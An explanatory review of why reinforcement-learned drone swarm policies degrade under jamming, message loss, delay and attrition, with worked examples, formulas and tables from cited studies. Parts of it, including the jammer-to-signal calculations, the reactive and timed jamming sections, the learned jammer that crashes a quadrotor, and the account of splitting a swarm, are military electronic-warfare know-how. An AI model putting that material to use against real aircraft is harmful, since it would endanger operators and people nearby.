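# Brittleness of learned drone swarm policies under jamming, communication loss and attrition

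## What is a learned swarm policy, and what makes it brittle?

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that carry out a task together, each choosing its own movements based on its sensor readings and radio messages from the others. The rule that turns these inputs into the next movement is the drone's *policy*. Engineers can write this rule by hand or train a neural network to learn it in a simulator. The network starts with random behaviour, its attempts are scored, and after each batch it is adjusted slightly to raise the score. The result is a learned policy, which outperforms hand-designed controllers on some tasks.

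Learned policies can also show *brittleness*, a large loss of performance when conditions differ modestly from those in training. For military drones, an enemy deliberately creates such differences. *Electronic warfare* is the use of radio energy to block, deceive or detect an enemy's systems, and the defence against it. It includes *jamming*, or transmitting interference so that a receiver cannot recover the wanted signal, and *spoofing*, or transmitting a false signal that a receiver accepts as real. Guns and interceptors cause *attrition*, the permanent loss of swarm members during a mission.

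### What goes in and what comes out

Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs*, built a policy for drones that follow a leader without radio contact. Seven of its inputs give the drone's own velocity and orientation. Another 42 describe up to six neighbours, with seven numbers for each: relative position, relative velocity, and a flag that marks whether the slot holds a real neighbour. A 72-by-12 grid from a laser scanner gives the distance to nearby obstacles. The network outputs three numbers that specify the velocity at which the drone should fly next. In *CrazyMARL*, by Lorentz, Wahba and colleagues (2025), two small quadrotors carry a load on cables. Each drone's network directly sets the power of its four motors, instead of a velocity, 250 times a second, using the drone's own motion, the load's motion and the other drone's position.

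Most swarm policies also take in messages. Some messages carry a teammate's sensor readings, such as its coordinates, its velocity or the landmarks it has detected (Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues, 2026, *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*). In other systems, the networks develop their own code during training. In the system studied in *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), each agent broadcasts its last action and 32 variables, each of which can take 32 values. No engineer assigned those values a meaning, so the receiver has little basis for telling a genuine message from a forged one.

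### How training works

All these systems use *reinforcement learning*, which is learning by trial and error to maximise a reward that the designer writes. The reward in Choi and colleagues' simulator subtracts points when a drone comes within 1.6 metres of a neighbour, strays more than 2 metres from the centre of the group or gets close to an obstacle. It adds points for level flight at the leader's altitude and for keeping neighbours in view. A collision subtracts 10 points and ends the attempt.

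Two networks learn together. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. Training makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than the critic estimated. Choi and colleagues ran 512 simulated worlds in parallel for 500 million time steps.

Everything the network can do comes from those steps. The reward shapes its outputs only for inputs that appeared in training. The network still produces outputs for other inputs, but they were never tested during training to see whether they make sense.

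*Multi-agent reinforcement learning* (MARL) trains several agents together in this way. Its usual mathematical model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP:

$$\langle\, \mathcal{N},\ \mathcal{S},\ \{\mathcal{A}_i\},\ P,\ R,\ \{\Omega_i\},\ O,\ \gamma \,\rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of agents and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of possible states of the world. Each agent $i$ picks an action from its own set $\mathcal{A}_i$. The function $P$ gives the probability of the next state once all have acted, and $R$ is the team's shared reward. No agent has access to the full state. Each receives only an observation, which includes any incoming messages. The function $O$ produces this observation from the state, and $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive. The team aims to maximise the expected *return*, $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t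 \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $\pi$ is the team's policy and $r_t$ the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 percent of an immediate one.

A simulator contains the full state even though the drones will never have it, and most methods exploit this. *Centralized training, decentralized execution* means training with information about the whole team, then letting each agent act on its own observations and messages. The idea began in planning research in 2002, according to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), which calls it "quite vague" and counts as centralized any information that agents will lack once they act alone. Three algorithms recur in the experiments:

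- **MADDPG** (2017) gives every agent its own actor and its own critic, and each critic takes in the observations and actions of all agents during training.
- **MAPPO** (2021) trains the actors against a central critic and limits how far a policy can move in a single update.
- **QMIX** (2018) has each agent estimate the value of its own possible actions, and during training a further network combines those estimates into one value for the team, such that a rise in one agent's estimate never lowers the team's.

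The critic is used only in simulation. During execution, teammates in the system that Hu and colleagues studied can influence one another's decisions only through broadcast messages, and the networks learned to use those messages while every message arrived. Kafadar and colleagues note that most methods for learning to communicate assume reliable links during execution.

### Distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a policy encounters in training and those it encounters in use. The difference may look small to a person. Choi and colleagues deliberately left the drone's own position out of their policy's inputs, although the drone computes it. Given the position, the network could have learned to make certain turns at certain coordinates, which would work on the training map but fail on any other.

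Communication conditions can also differ between training and deployment. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (Mednikov and Gal, 2026) describes policies that train with synchronised, lossless messages and often degrade sharply when messages arrive late or not at all. The size of the drop depends on the task. Hu and colleagues trained teams with perfect links in battles of the video game StarCraft II, a standard test bed in which each agent controls one unit. They then dropped 90 percent of the messages, and the receiving networks skipped the missing ones. The win rate fell from 81.8 to 74.3 percent in a battle with eight identical units, and from 57.9 to 13.5 percent in a harder scenario with six units. Because a 90 percent loss is severe, these figures illustrate how dependence on messages varies between tasks better than they illustrate brittleness in the strict sense.

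A learned policy can be robust to the kinds of disturbance its training covered. Lorentz and colleagues randomly varied motor strength, sensor noise and starting positions during training, and pushed the simulated drones and their load. In simulation, the resulting policy recovered from 80 percent of harsh situations, while a conventional controller recovered from 44 percent.

### A worked example: the missing message that becomes a position

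Suppose two targets stand beside a road, one at kilometre 1 and one at kilometre 5. Drone A picks the nearer one and broadcasts that target's kilometre mark, and drone B has to take the other. Every message arrives during training, so B's network only ever receives the values 1 and 5. Many internal rules would let B choose correctly every time in training. A simple one is to fly to kilometre 5 if the value is below 3 and to kilometre 1 if it is above 3.

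Suppose jamming destroys A's message. B's network has a fixed number of inputs, so the software fills the missing one with a zero. Zero is below 3, so B flies to kilometre 5, as it would if A had announced a target near the start of the road. If A has also chosen kilometre 5, both drones go there and neither goes to the other target.

If A chooses each target half the time and the *message loss rate* (the share of messages that do not arrive) is $p$, the pair fails in $p/2$ of its missions, or one in ten at 20 percent loss and one in two under complete jamming. Two drones that trained without radio could settle on a fixed convention, with A always flying to kilometre 1 and B to kilometre 5. They would sometimes fly further than necessary, but jamming would not affect their performance.

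Real policies have hundreds of inputs, and the meaning of a zero depends on the coordinates. If the inputs are relative positions, zero puts the teammate at the drone's own position, and a policy that has learned to keep its distance may swerve. Padding with zeros is harmless if it occurs throughout training. *LAMARL* (2025), a method for teams of ground-level robots moving in two dimensions, routinely fills unused neighbour slots with zeros, so its network learns what they mean. A flag for missing data, like the one Choi and colleagues use, explicitly distinguishes missing data from a real zero, but it helps only if it changes during training. If it always reads "present" in training, "missing" is another input value the network has never processed.

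Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with the whole team's observations. At test time, each teammate's observation arrived with a probability drawn at random between 0 and 1, and zeros replaced any that were missing. They compared these agents with agents that only ever had their own observations, and with agents whose training already included random gaps filled with zeros. In the SpreadXY-2 task, two agents must cover two landmarks, but one knows only the east–west positions and the other only the north–south ones. In SpeakerListener, a stationary agent signals to a moving one which landmark to visit. In the standard version of this task, the moving agent observes the signal directly, so it still receives it when agents don't share observations. Returns closer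 to zero are better.

| Task and algorithm | Own observations only | Zeros appear only at test time | Zeros appear in training too |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadXY-2, QMIX | −177.8 | −201.2 | −157.2 |
| SpeakerListener, QMIX | −24.9 | −40.5 | −25.2 |
| SpeakerListener, MAPPO | −59.6 | −39.3 | −28.2 |

Under QMIX, agents that had learned to rely on shared observations did worse than agents that had never had them, as in the road example. Under MAPPO they did better, so the harm depends on the algorithm as well as the task. Practice with zeros removed most of the damage in all three rows, but it didn't always help. With IPPO, a relative of MAPPO without the central critic, the agents that had practised scored −45.2 on SpeakerListener, below both other groups. Each average comes from only three training runs.

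Kim, Cho and Sung had already proposed the remedy, blanking messages at random during training, in *Message-Dropout* (2019). *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) reported that a policy trained with a quarter of its messages blanked was substantially more robust to other loss rates than one trained on perfect links.

### Robustness and resilience

Two different things can go wrong when a disruption strikes. Performance may drop while it lasts, and it may stay low afterwards. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a study of 82,620 experiments, give each a formula. *Robustness* is the expected return of a fixed policy $\pi$ while a disruption $u$, drawn from a set $\mathcal{U}$, persists:

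$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{U}}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]\right]$$

*Resilience* is the expected return once the disruption has ended, starting in the disturbed state $s_u$ that it left behind:

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_u}\big[V^{\pi}(s_u)\big]$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s_u)$ stands for the return that the policy can expect from $s_u$ onwards with no further disruption.

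In the road example, robustness is the average score while jamming blocks some messages. Resilience depends on what B does when the link comes back with both drones already halfway to kilometre 5. B never encountered that state in training, so it may or may not turn round.

Both formulas give a level of return. Measuring how much performance a policy keeps requires comparing that level with its undisturbed return, because a policy that performs poorly everywhere loses little under disruption. Both formulas also average over the set $\mathcal{U}$, so a policy can score well despite one disastrous disruption among many mild ones.

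A policy can have one property without the other, and Li and colleagues show both cases with pairs of simulated quadrotors. In the first, each drone had its own goal, and small errors, chosen to mislead, entered the observations continuously. The drones reached roughly the right area but kept drifting off their goals. Once the errors stopped, they flew to the goals without trouble. That policy was resilient and not robust. In the second case the two drones shared a goal, and the disruption consisted of more and larger obstacles. They still got there, with minor collisions. The test of recovery then removed the extra obstacles and started the drones from where the disruption had left them, close to the goal. One accelerated too hard and overshot, and afterwards neither could settle. This policy was robust and not resilient, and Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the unfamiliar starting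 point: in the ordinary trials the drones began much further away. (The headings in the paper's appendix swap the two labels, but the text beneath them is clear.)

Much of the MARL literature uses "robustness" and "resilience" interchangeably, which matters most for attrition. A destroyed drone does not come back, so the disruption never ends. By these definitions, the performance of the survivors therefore measures robustness, even where a paper calls it resilience.

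### The disruptions

The Dec-POMDP helps to sort what an enemy, or bad luck, can do to a swarm, because different disruptions change different parts of it.

**Missing and late messages** change the observations. Digital radios attach an error check to each packet and discard packets that fail it, so in the usual model a message arrives intact or not at all. A late message is accurate but out of date, giving a teammate's position from some steps earlier.

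**False messages** also change the observations, but the receiver gets a plausible value instead of a gap. An attacker can alter a message in transit, or take over a drone and broadcast from it under its legitimate identity.

**Lost and faulty members** change the team. An agent that has a *fail-stop failure* stops acting, and the others can tell it is gone. A *Byzantine teammate* stays active but acts or reports wrongly, because of a fault or enemy control, and the others keep coordinating with it.

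**False positions** arise when jamming or spoofing disrupts satellite navigation (GNSS, such as GPS). The drone's estimate of its own location is then missing or wrong, and so is every position it shares. Laboratory flights can easily miss this problem. *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested learned policies on up to eight real quadrotors, but a motion-capture system in the room supplied their positions 100 times a second.

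**Unfamiliar opponents** change the function $P$, because an opponent that does not learn is part of the environment. In the StarCraft battles above, the enemy is the game's built-in program at one fixed difficulty. A human adversary can look for moves that the policy never faced in training.

Nearly all the evidence on these disruptions comes from simulation. The agents are units in a video game, points that move on a plane, or modelled quadrotors, and messages are often dropped at random, each independently of the others. These experiments can establish that a failure mechanism exists and compare two policies under identical conditions, but they cannot show how often the failure would occur over a battlefield, where interference comes in patterns that independent message loss does not reproduce. Real flights of learned swarm policies are few and small. Lorentz and colleagues flew two drones,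 and Choi and colleagues flew five. Choi and colleagues remark that learning-based approaches to flight without communication have mostly stayed in simulation. *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulation study with two drones, still lists tests on real aircraft as future work.

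## What does jamming do to the radio links between drones?

Jamming disrupts a radio link at the receiver. The receiving drone's antenna picks up its teammate's signal and the jammer's interference together, and whether the radio can recover the message depends mainly on their relative strength. Engineers measure this with the *jammer-to-signal ratio* (J/S), the interference power at the receiving antenna divided by the power of the wanted signal there.

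### The jamming calculation

In free space, with nothing to block or reflect the waves, received power falls with the square of the distance. This gives

$$\frac{J}{S}=\frac{P_j\,G_j}{P_s\,G_s}\left(\frac{d_s}{d_j}\right)^2$$

Here $P_j$ and $P_s$ are the transmitting powers of the jammer and the sending drone, and $d_j$ and $d_s$ are their distances from the receiver. The antenna gains $G_j$ and $G_s$ measure how strongly each transmitting antenna concentrates power towards the receiver. The formula assumes that both transmissions occupy the same bandwidth and that the receiving antenna is equally sensitive towards the jammer and the sender. Engineers usually give the ratio in decibels (ten times its base-10 logarithm), so a ratio of 1 is 0 dB and a ratio of 4 is about 6 dB.

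Suppose drones transmit 0.1 watts and fly 200 metres apart, while a jammer with the same antenna gain transmits 10 watts from 2 kilometres away. The jammer has 100 times the power at ten times the distance, so J/S is 100 × (200/2,000)² = 1, or 0 dB. J/S falls to 0.25, or about −6 dB, if the drones move to 100 metres apart, and rises to about +6 dB if they spread out to 400 metres.

How much interference a link tolerates depends on the radio. *On the Resilience of 5G NR Against Jamming* (Michaelides, Lula and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from a commercial 5G network in which service became intolerable once the jamming exceeded the signal by about 5 dB. With that tolerance, the drones in the example could fly roughly 350 metres apart.

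*Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (Warrington, 2022), an article for electronic warfare officers, uses the term *parity distance* for the spacing between drones at which a teammate's signal is as strong as the jammer's. In the example, it is a tenth of the distance to the jammer, so a drone 2 kilometres from the jammer could receive messages from a teammate 150 metres away but not from one 300 metres away. Whether a link works depends on the spacing between the drones as well as their distance from the jammer. A policy that spreads the drones out to search an area may therefore cut off the messages it needs for its next decision.

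A link can also fail in only one direction. If the two drones are in line with the jammer, one 1.9 kilometres from it and the other 2.1 kilometres, J/S is about +0.4 dB at the nearer drone and −0.4 dB at the farther one. If their radios fail once J/S reaches 0 dB, the farther drone receives every message from the nearer one but cannot get a reply through.

Terrain changes the numbers considerably. *A Robust UAV-Based Approach for Power-Modulated Jammer Localization Using DoA* (2024) uses a model with an adjustable exponent in place of the square, plus a random term for the surroundings. Without the random term, an exponent of 2.7 turns the 0 dB in the example into −7 dB, and an exponent of 4 turns it into −20 dB, because the closer transmitter gains an advantage when power falls faster with distance. Warrington uses an exponent of 4 for antennas near the ground. Drones high above the ground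 are usually closer to the free-space case, which helps the jammer.

A swarm can learn to exploit this geometry. In *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior*, Lourenço and Grilo (2025) trained four simulated drones with a reward based on the average and lowest capacity of their links. Each drone could move and could turn its antenna's least sensitive direction towards the jammer. The learned policy maintained consistent communication and needed less computation than searching through possible formations. However, its inputs included the jammer's exact position, which a real swarm would have to estimate. The simulated jammer's power was 100 dBm, or 10 million watts, so the absolute capacities are a poor guide to the performance of real equipment.

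### Broadband, reactive and timed jamming

**Broadband jamming**, or barrage jamming, fills a wide range of frequencies with continuous noise. Because it requires little knowledge of the target's radio, Michaelides and colleagues consider it far more likely than more selective attacks. However, a jammer that covers ten times the width of the swarm's channel puts only a tenth of its power into that channel, which lowers J/S by 10 dB. The US Army course text *Jamming Concepts* points out that broadband jamming also affects friendly radios on the same frequencies.

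Wider communication channels can help for the same reason. Michaelides and colleagues simulated a phone network with twelve weak jammers. In one frequency range, packet loss was about 45 percent on 20-megahertz channels and about 20 percent on 50-megahertz channels. At much higher frequencies, it was about 10 percent on 50-megahertz channels and zero on 400-megahertz channels.

A **reactive jammer** transmits only when it detects a transmission, which saves energy and makes it harder to locate. A drone that checks a channel before transmitting may therefore find it clear and still lose the message. *JamShield* (2025) reports over-the-air laboratory tests with reactive, constant and random jammers.

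**Timed jamming** uses bursts, either on a fixed schedule or at moments when a missing message does the most damage.

A jammer's range depends on the design of its signal as well as its power. The survey *UAV Traffic Management* (2022) describes tests by Pärlin, Alam and Le Moullec on two remote-control systems. At the same power, a jammer designed around the target's communication protocol worked at 2.4 times the distance of one that swept across frequencies for one system, and 5.7 times for the other. In free space, the sweeping jammer would need about 6 and 32 times the power, respectively, to match those distances.

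### How little jamming is enough?

*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) studied the timing of jamming with a simulated quadrotor that moved in a vertical plane and received its motor commands over a network. While jamming blocked new commands, the motors held the last one. A jamming policy learned to make the drone crash, defined as exceeding a limit on its tilt or position, with as little jamming as possible.

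The comparison included a *periodic* jammer, which sent regular bursts, and a *greedy* jammer, which transmitted whenever a model predicted that the held command would immediately make the drone less stable. Against one of the four flight controllers, the learned jammer needed 0.654 seconds of jamming per failure, compared with 0.920 for the periodic jammer and 1.830 for the greedy one. The other controllers gave different rankings:

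| Flight controller | Average time between commands | Periodic | Greedy | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.040 s | 1.994 s | 2.074 s | 0.755 s |
| Learned A | 0.108 s | 0.602 s | 1.558 s | 1.068 s |
| Learned B | 0.206 s | 0.637 s | 1.846 s | 1.237 s |
| Learned C | 0.257 s | 0.920 s | 1.830 s | 0.654 s |

Periodic jamming needed the least jamming time to crash controllers A and B, because its rhythm happened to match their timing. The learned jammer's advantage against controller C is uncertain, since its result had a standard deviation of 0.195 seconds across three training runs. The learned jammer's clearest advantage was against the conventional controller, which the greedy jammer failed to crash in 42 percent of trials. A single unbroken 3.2-second block of jamming crashed that controller in 91 percent of trials. The learned jammer crashed it in every trial, and needed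 1.24 seconds of jamming or less in 95 percent of them.

These figures apply to one drone's command link. A swarm member that runs its policy on board still controls its motors when a link fails, and loses only information from its teammates. Even so, the experiment shows that the total duration of jamming is a poor measure of the damage.

### Independent loss and bursts

Research on learned control over a radio link typically assumes that each message is lost independently, according to *Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding* (2025). This assumption makes long blackouts almost impossible. With 25 percent independent loss, the probability of losing every message in a given run of 20 is $0.25^{20}$, or about $10^{-12}$. At ten messages a second, the first such two-second blackout would take more than 4,000 years to appear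 on average.

The Gilbert–Elliott model produces bursts of loss by switching a link between a good state and a bad one. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Header Compression under Model Uncertainty* (2023) defines the switching by the average length of the bad periods and the share of time they occupy. In the simplest version, every message arrives in the good state and none arrives in the bad one. Suppose bad periods last 20 steps on average and good ones 60, so that the average loss is again 25 percent. A bad period then continues from one step to the next with probability 0.95 and has a 38 percent chance ($0.95^{19}$) of lasting at least 20 steps. At ten messages a second, a blackout of at least two seconds begins about every 21 seconds on average.

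Training with independent message loss gives a policy plenty of practice at handling gaps of one or two messages, but almost none at acting for 20 steps without receiving a message, even when the average loss rate is the same as on a link with such long outages.

The assumption that links fail independently is just as questionable. Suppose a drone listens to five teammates and each message has a 25 percent chance of being lost. If the losses are independent, all five messages are lost together about once in a thousand steps. If strong interference at the drone's own receiver causes the losses, all five are lost together in one step out of four.

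Some tests include bursts of message loss, but not all of them are demanding. Hu and colleagues' method for reconstructing missing messages kept working on a bursty channel, but the average gap there was only 1.43 times as long as with independent losses, or about 14 steps instead of 10 at 90 percent loss. Kafadar and colleagues used independent failures and list losses that cluster in time as an open problem.

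Bursts can also weaken simple remedies such as sending every message twice, because both copies can be lost in the same burst. *AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) tested duplication with four agents that followed radioed waypoints on a grid, using fixed rules instead of learned policies. With 80 percent independent loss, the agents reached 10.0 percent of their waypoints with single messages and 21.9 percent with duplicates, compared with 96.7 percent on a perfect link. Duplication cuts the loss rate from 80 to 64 percent (0.8²) only if the two copies fail independently. The paper reports that duplicates kept an advantage on a bursty channel, but its size must depend on how far apart the copies are sent compared with the length of a burst.

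### How a swarm splits

Drones often relay messages for one another, so a swarm can stay connected even when its outer members are out of direct range. This makes some links much more important than others.

In this example, six drones are in a line, split into two groups of three. Neighbours within each group are 100 metres apart, and the gap between the groups is 250 metres. The 10-watt jammer from the earlier example is 2 kilometres off to the side, and the radios fail when J/S reaches 0 dB. J/S is about −6 dB between neighbours within a group, so their messages get through, but it is about +2 dB across the gap, so messages between the groups are lost. Only one of the five links between neighbours has failed, but nine of the 15 pairs of drones can no longer exchange information.

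The average loss rate also doesn't show that the swarm has split. Sixty percent of pairs have lost contact, but if a simulator dropped each message independently with 60 percent probability, every drone would still receive something from every other within a few steps. In the split swarm, drones communicate perfectly within their own group and receive nothing from the other, so both groups can choose the same target, as the two drones did in the road example.

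Separation can reinforce itself. If the groups continue their tasks and drift from 250 to 500 metres apart, J/S across the gap rises by another 6 dB. The jammer could then lose three quarters of its power without the link returning. To reunite, the drones need behaviour that works without messages, such as flying to a meeting point chosen before take-off. A learned policy is unlikely to learn this behaviour if its training never included a lasting split.

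Abolhassani, Erpek and colleagues (2025) warn in *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that jamming can split a swarm's network into groups that cannot communicate with each other. Lourenço and Grilo warn that one broken link can lead to further failures across the network. Neither study measures how often these failures happen or how a learned flight policy behaves afterwards.

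### Radio models and measured links

Some learning studies calculate link quality from distance and power instead of dropping messages at random. Lourenço and Grilo do this, and so does *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative UAV Relay Networks* (2025), in which drones serve ground users in a 120 by 120 metre area while jammers transmit at constant power. *Achieving Hiding and Smart Anti-Jamming Communication* (2025) places a reactive jammer on a moving drone and calculates signal strength with the free-space formula. All three studies train in a simulated radio environment.

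Measurements suggest that even an unjammed link is harder to model than this. *Designing, Deployment and Field Testing of C2Stack for Networked Intelligent Software-Defined UAVs* (2026) reports that the data rate between drones varied strongly in flight tests. Performance did not always follow standard noise distributions, even when the drones held their positions, and the paper concludes that models may need parameters that change over time.

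Measurements under jamming are scarcer because, according to Michaelides and colleagues, experimenters need expensive spectrum licences, many countries prohibit jamming devices even for research, and a test signal could disrupt emergency services. Radio conditions also change between trials, which makes fair comparison difficult. Michaelides and colleagues therefore released a simulated jammer for ns-3, a widely used network simulator. Connecting such a simulator to a swarm's flight simulator would let movement, interference and message loss affect one another during training, but the results would still need to be checked against recordings from real jammed links.

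### Learning to defend the link

Learned policies can also control the radio. Abolhassani and colleagues used QMIX to train pairs of transmitters and receivers to avoid a reactive jammer. At each step, each transmitter chose a channel and a power level based on the power its receiver detected on each channel, its previous choice and the resulting reward. The reward rose with the data rate and fell when pairs interfered with each other. The jammer monitored one channel at a time and reacted when the total power there exceeded a threshold. It then either stayed or moved to the next channel, with fixed probabilities.

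The first test had ten pairs and either ten, eight or four channels, and no two pairs could share a channel. The benchmark was an *oracle*, an ideal controller that is given the jammer's channel. It fills every clear channel at full power and places one pair on the jammer's channel, transmitting just below the detection threshold. QMIX came close to the oracle when channels were plentiful and fell further behind with four. With four channels, even the oracle can have only three pairs transmit at full power and one below the threshold, while the other six stay silent.

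The second test allowed distant pairs to share a channel and added random signal fading. It compared QMIX with two hand-written rules. One, UCB (upper confidence bound), favours channels that have worked well or have seldom been tried. The other stays on a channel while that channel works and otherwise moves to the one with the least interference. With ten pairs on four channels, QMIX achieved over 50 percent more reward than these rules by the end of training.

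That margin is over two simple rules, and the experiment included no other learned method. The jammer followed one fixed set of rules. The pairs stayed in fixed positions, so the test did not cover how drones in a flying swarm move relative to each other. It measured data rate but included no mission that depended on the messages. Abolhassani and colleagues leave learning jammers, multiple jammers, delays and noisy sensing to future work.

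A radio policy of this kind can be brittle in the same way as a flight policy, because a jammer that behaves differently from those in training creates a distribution shift. Abolhassani and colleagues suggest continuing to train during deployment, where agents upload their experience to a central server and receive updated networks. They expect more frequent updates to help most when channels are scarce, but the swarm then has the least capacity to send the data.

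## What happens when messages between drones are lost or late?

When a message doesn't arrive, the receiving drone's software has to fill the gap in the policy's inputs with a substitute, such as zeros, a marker for "missing", the last message received or a prediction. A late message causes a different problem because it gives the policy a real value that is out of date.

### Old information that looks new

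A drone flying at 15 metres a second travels 7.5 metres in half a second. If its position report takes that long to arrive, the receiving drone avoids a position the sender has already left. A policy trained with instant messages usually has no input for a message's age, so it processes a late report as if it were current.

Such a message can do more harm than silence. Suppose the receiver needs a quantity, such as a teammate's distance from the centre of the group, that fluctuates around a known average with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between its present value and its value when the message was sent. The expected squared error is then

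$$E_{\text{silence}}=\sigma^2,\qquad E_{\text{age unknown}}=2\sigma^2(1-\rho),\qquad E_{\text{age known}}=\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$$

When no message arrives, the receiver assumes the average value. If it has a message of unknown age, it treats the old value as current. If it knows the age, it can multiply the old value's distance from the average by $\rho$, which is 1 for a fresh message and typically falls as the message ages. Once $\rho$ drops below one half, treating the old value as current gives a larger error than assuming the average. At $\rho=0.2$, the error is $\sigma^2$ with no message, $1.6\sigma^2$ with a message of unknown age and $0.96\sigma^2$ with one of known age, so the old message helps slightly, but only if the receiver knows its age.

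Hu and colleagues compared several ways to fill in for lost messages in StarCraft battles. The teams had trained with perfect links but lost 90 percent of their messages in these battles. The table gives win rates in percent over 1,000 battles.

| Battle | Perfect link | All messages discarded | Lost messages skipped | Last message repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 identical units | 81.8 | 51.6 | 74.3 | 76.3 |
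| 5 units of two types | 80.8 | 50.6 | 61.9 | 61.4 |
| 3 units, little need to cooperate | 93.0 | 70.9 | 81.4 | 74.0 |
| 5 units against 6 | 39.3 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 0.5 |
| 6 units in a corridor | 57.9 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 16.5 |

At this loss rate, a repeated message is ten steps old on average. Repeating old messages still worked better than discarding all messages in four of the five battles. In the battle of five against six, however, the team won 0.5 percent of the time with repeated messages and 2.5 percent when it discarded everything, including the tenth of messages that arrived. Both rates are near zero, but their 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap.

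### Teammates with different pictures of the world

Delay can break coordination even if all drones follow the same sensible rule. Suppose the rule is that whichever of two drones is closer to a target takes it. Both fly towards the target at 20 metres a second, and their position reports take two seconds to arrive. Drone A is now 300 metres from the target, but the latest report it has from drone B puts B at 350 metres. Drone B is at 310 metres, and its latest report from A puts A at 340 metres. Each drone therefore calculates that it is closer, and both take the target.

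Drone A is 300 metres from the target, and an old report from drone B gives B's distance as 350 metres, so A takes the target. B is 310 metres away, and an old report from A gives A's distance as 340 metres, so B takes it too. Both reports were correct when sent, but the drones have since moved closer. If both were flying away from the target, the same delay could make each appear farther away than its teammate, and neither would take it.

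With more teammates, the parts of a single observation can also come from different moments. *Rainbow Delay Compensation* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models this by giving each pair of observer and observed object its own random delay. An agent may therefore combine its own current position with one teammate's position from one step ago and another's from three steps ago, even though the three may never have been in those positions at the same time.

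In these tests, a fixed delay of two steps reduced the win rate of a policy trained without delay from 84.8 percent to zero in a battle of five units against six. In a battle of three against five, the win rate fell from 99.7 percent to 64.6 percent with a two-step delay and 1.9 percent with a six-step delay. The delays applied to enemy positions as well as teammates' reports. A drone that tracks enemies with its own camera would get their positions almost immediately, so these figures probably overstate the effect of late radio messages alone.

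### Practice with missing messages

Kim and colleagues' message dropout, from 2019, is the oldest learned remedy in this group. During training, it drops each teammate's message independently, with probability $p$, by replacing the whole message with zeros. It always keeps the agent's own observation. With three agents, each network therefore trains with both messages, either one alone, or neither. After training, the method multiplies the weights on the message inputs by $1-p$, because more of those inputs are active than during training.

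Kim and colleagues designed message dropout partly to speed up learning, since messages from many teammates make the input large. Their main test had six or eight pursuers surrounding targets on a grid, and dropout rates of 0.2 to 0.3 worked best even with perfect links. When they then broke half the links, a team trained with dropout caught more targets than either a team trained on perfect links or one trained without communication. With every link broken, the team trained without communication did best, so dropout training reduced the dependence on messages but didn't remove it.

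A policy can also have a *memory* if it uses a recurrent network, which passes a set of internal values from one step to the next. These values can preserve a teammate's last position and help to estimate where it was heading. Memory alone gives little protection. All the policies in Fu and colleagues' tests were recurrent, including the one that fell to zero wins at a two-step delay. That policy had trained without delays, so nothing in training taught it to use its memory to correct for them.

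Training under poor conditions can itself make a policy brittle. In another of Fu and colleagues' tests, three pursuers chased a faster target. A policy trained with delays of three to nine steps, but with no method of compensating for them, scored 135.2 at a three-step delay and only 110.2 with no delay. A policy trained without delays scored 213.4 with no delay. The first policy may have learned to aim ahead of every reported position, which is a mistake when reports are current.

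### Predicting the missing message

A drone can predict what a missing message would have contained instead of changing its policy. In MARO, the method of Santos and colleagues, a recurrent network learns during training how the whole team's observations change from one step to the next. Each agent then runs its own copy of this network. At every step, the agent adds the predicted change to the previous observations, replaces predictions with any real messages that arrive, and feeds the completed set of observations to its policy.

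Kafadar and colleagues argue that this predictor wastes effort. It learns while the policy is still training, so much of its data comes from random experiments and from behaviour that the policy later abandons. Their version gives each training example the weight

$$w_t \propto \max(0,\ 1+\lambda \hat{A}_t)$$

where $\hat{A}_t$, the *advantage*, measures how much better an action turned out than the critic expected. With $\lambda=1$, the value they used, an example with an advantage of 1 counts twice as much as an average one, and an example with an advantage of −1 or less doesn't count at all. The predictor therefore concentrates on movements that the finished policy is likely to repeat.

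Both predictors were tested on five tasks with points that move on a plane. The policies were trained with full communication. The table shows average returns, and values closer to zero are better.

| Task | All messages, standard | 20% delivered, standard | None, standard | 20% delivered, weighted | None, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HearSee | −24.4 | −35.9 | −102.6 | −26.3 | −37.5 |
| SpreadXY-4 | −834.4 | −981.7 | −1,264.4 | −937.0 | −1,133.6 |
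| SpreadXY-2 | −153.8 | −171.4 | −213.8 | −163.5 | −188.9 |
| SpreadBlindfold | −423.4 | −421.5 | −422.0 | −423.5 | −424.6 |
| SpeakerListener | −27.2 | −26.6 | −27.0 | −29.0 | −27.4 |

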